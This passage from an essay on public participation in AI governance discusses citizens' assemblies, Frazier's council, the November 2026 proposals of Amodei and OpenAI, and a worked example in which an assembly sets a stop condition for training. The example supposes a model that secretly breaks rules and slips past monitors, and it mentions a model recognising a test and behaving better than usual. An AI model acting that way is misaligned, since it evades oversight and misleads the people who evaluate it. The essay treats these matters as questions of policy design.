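3. Local and national citizens' assemblies, with referendums where possible, feed into a global assembly that can approve, amend or replace the draft.

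The companies reach enough people for the first tier. ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users in June, and Google's Gemini has more than 900 million. It is less clear that their models could summarise the answers fairly. Landemore cites an investigation by *The Economist* that compared 25 models with the World Values Survey, which covers 88 countries. The models' answers often reflected more extreme values than the average respondent's, and some models' answers were more secular or individualist than those of any society in the survey. The answers also tended to understate how much people's morals differ. A summary by such a model might reduce millions of religious objections to a vague wish for respect.

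Landemore would report results by region and have several models debate the draft, which might leave a record of the positions they abandoned. This would help less if the models had similar biases, and she accepts that a few companies would still control them all. Outsiders could check the summary more directly if the companies published the answers without names. If 2% of people raised an objection, a random sample of 2,000 answers would contain about 40 examples of it, enough for a few readers to notice if the summary left it out.

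The companies could also stop after the first tier and claim that humanity had approved their rules. Landemore wants governments and the United Nations to take charge of the last tier to prevent this. She admits that the first draft would have limited legitimacy. But she points out that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and later generations corrected them. American women waited more than 130 years for a constitutional right to vote. People might not get that long to correct a constitution for AI, so the first draft should lapse unless the second tier confirms it by a fixed date.

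### Frazier's council

Kevin Frazier proposes a council of 100 randomly selected Americans that would choose constitutions for AI models to follow, so it would not have to keep up with each new model. Each constitution would last two years, long enough for about nine new model versions at Anthropic's recent pace. If a constitution stopped working because models had changed, Frazier would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that evaluates AI models, call the council back and suggest amendments.

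That would give CAISI a lot of influence. It would help prepare the members' training, screen the draft constitutions, report on how models trained on each one behaved, and decide when the council needed to meet again. Members who depended on one agency for all this would struggle to notice its mistakes. Industry experts would also help write the members' training material.

Frazier expects few developers to give up federal contracts to avoid the council's constitutions, and thinks private customers would come to prefer models that met the same standard. But a developer could still follow different rules when training other models, including the ones it uses internally, which may be the most dangerous.

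### The proposals of 30 November

On 30 November 2026 Amodei published an outline for a law on frontier AI. A few hours later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, published their own proposal for limits.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but wants the industry to slow down enough to proceed safely. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out his five principles for legislation:

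- Developers would assess risks when they start to train a frontier model or use it internally, as well as before release, and would make serious incidents public.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test and audit models, and officials could block training, internal use or release if the risk to society was unacceptable.
- Every frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators.
- Developers would wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors, and an agency could extend the wait.
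- Officials could stop the training or use of a model if its safeguards did not match its capabilities.

The public would learn more under this plan than it does now. People could still sue, because Amodei wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they obeyed the new rules. But none of the five principles gives citizens a direct part in the decisions. Amodei said in September that he supported regulation because "the government and the public needs to have a stake" (Rupar 2026). He seems to think a law made by elected representatives gives the public that stake.

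Amodei's plan could give citizens a larger part with few other changes. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that a qualified agency would set the capability thresholds and that Amodei suggests no figures for them. Somebody has to decide which risks are "unacceptable", and an assembly could tell the agency how much risk to allow. The waiting period would also give the public some time to take part. A new assembly as quick as Korea's could not finish within 90 days, but a standing one could. Anthropic is trying a voluntary wait of only 14 days, which might be enough for a few trained members to hear evidence on one question.

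In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz supports most of the principles but doubts that they would have much force. He says companies could game the required risk reports, and that embedded evaluators have not received the full employee-like access they were promised, partly because companies want to protect their intellectual property. In *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Brittney Ball (2026) had complained in September that Amodei never said who he would explain his models to. She quotes his admission about Anthropic's own reports that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Independent audits would help with that if the auditors could publish their findings.

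OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and Brockman, argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. In a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman wrote that soon "society will have to decide" how much smarter than people AI may become. But Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that the plan relies on standards agreed between companies and gives governments no specific role. Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies complied, or what would happen if one didn't.

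They suggest basing the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as unsure of the next word as someone choosing among 10 equally likely words, so a lower figure means better prediction. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who proposed the idea on 22 November, admits that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. It would also be a poor subject for public consultation, because nobody can judge from the number alone whether a model is too dangerous. Citizens could more sensibly decide what people must still be able to do, such as understand why a model acted and switch it off.

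The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence* reports that in 2023 OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wanted the limits and goals of superintelligent systems to be decided democratically. More than three years later, Altman still describes this as a decision for society.

According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control. Congress would then decide whether anyone may build such a system, which is a more basic question than how quickly to build it.

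### A stop condition, from start to finish

Suppose Congress passes a law like Amodei's and asks an assembly of 150 Americans to set one condition under which a developer must stop training a model. The members hear from engineers, patients, security officials and critics of AI companies. They decide that training must stop if the people and software monitoring a model miss more than 5% of the times it secretly breaks rules, a limit they choose from several options.

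Engineers then write a test with 200 tasks, each of which leads the model to break a rule secretly. In October an evaluator reports that the monitors missed 9 of the 200 violations, or 4.5%. That is below the limit, but the true rate may not be. If the true rate were exactly 5%, the monitors would miss 9 or fewer about 45% of the time.

Whether training must stop therefore depends on who has the burden of proof. If the developer must show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 5%, the model passes only with 4 misses or fewer, so training stops. If officials must show with the same confidence that the rate is above 5%, they can act only after 16 misses or more, so training continues. The two rules conflict for any result from 5 to 15 misses, and statistics can't settle which one to use. The choice depends on whether a needless delay is worse than a missed danger, so the assembly should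 make it beforehand. In this case the members had put the burden of proof on the developer.

Officials order the company to stop within two days. The company can fix its monitoring or ask for a larger test, since it would pass a 1,000-task test with up to 38 misses. Sixty days later, a new assembly reviews the case. Its members ask whether the evaluator reported promptly, whether officials and the company obeyed the law, and whether 5% was a sensible limit. A panel of 12 members also examines the secret evidence.

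| Step | What the public sees | What stays secret |
|---|---|---|
| The assembly sets the condition | The briefings, the votes, the limit and who must prove what | Nothing, unless a briefing would help an attacker |
| Engineers write the test | What it measures, how many tasks it has and the pass mark | The tasks, so that the developer can't train the model to pass them |
| The evaluator reports | The company's name and the number of misses | Flaws that nobody has fixed and details of how the model works |
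| Officials stop the training | The order, its date and its legal basis | Details of how the company protects the model's files |
| A new assembly reviews the case | The findings, including any disagreement | The evidence that only the panel of 12 has seen |

Most of the process can therefore be public. But the process would fail if the evaluator were too close to the company. To stop developers choosing a lenient evaluator, Anthropic has suggested a system that rates evaluators and assigns them to companies, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a cold war playbook*. The process could also fail if the model recognised the test and behaved better than usual, because a low number of misses would then prove little.

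Officials might also refuse to act. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* reports that another Anthropic proposal would effectively make the Commerce Department the only agency able to stop a model, so one reluctant secretary could prevent any model from being stopped. Congress could instead make the stop automatic unless officials publish their reasons for overriding it, and let a court review those reasons. Anthropic's proposal would apply only when 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage are at stake. An assembly could reasonably decide whether the threshold should be 50 deaths, rather than 10 or 500.

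### If China does not wait

An assembly that sets in advance a condition for stopping does not have to slow companies down, because they can keep training while it meets. They lose time only if the condition is met and they have to stop. Competition with China is therefore a reason to avoid stopping too often, but only a weak reason not to consult the public beforehand.

Suppose the United States is 26 weeks ahead of China and each pause in development shortens that lead by six weeks, the same length as Anthropic's minimum delay to its next model. Four pauses would leave a lead of two weeks. Intelligence analysts can estimate the lead, and engineers can estimate how much safer each pause makes a model. An assembly could decide in advance how to weigh the risk of an accident at home against the risk of a more powerful Chinese government, for instance by allowing pauses to use up half the lead.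 Its members would need a rough estimate of the lead, but they would not need to know the intelligence sources behind it.

According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), Amodei wants the United States to enlarge its lead over China by blocking shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment and cutting off China's remote access to data centres. A larger lead would give American developers more room to be careful. Trump uses the danger of China catching up to argue for lighter rules. Export controls might provide more time, but they could also convince Beijing that American talk of safety is a way to hold China back, and make a shared limit harder to negotiate.

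Publicity also has drawbacks here. If an American company announced that it had stopped training, China would learn that the company may have a powerful new model and that now is a good time to catch up. Officials might reasonably delay that announcement for a few weeks while they warned Beijing privately through the new incident hotline between the two governments, which Amodei welcomes. But they have no such reason to hide the stop condition itself. If the race is a stag hunt, each side needs to know when the other will hold back, and it learns more from a published rule than from a general promise to be careful.

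An American assembly would still give Chinese citizens no say. China has some experience of consulting random samples of citizens, though only on local matters. In 2005 the leaders of Zeguo, a township in Zhejiang province, invited a random sample of residents to a deliberative poll on which of 30 building projects to pay for. About 235 completed it, and the local people's congress funded their top 12. Local party leaders had decided to hold the poll and had chosen the 30 projects, so Beijing probably would not let a similar group decide when a Chinese company must stop training an AI model.
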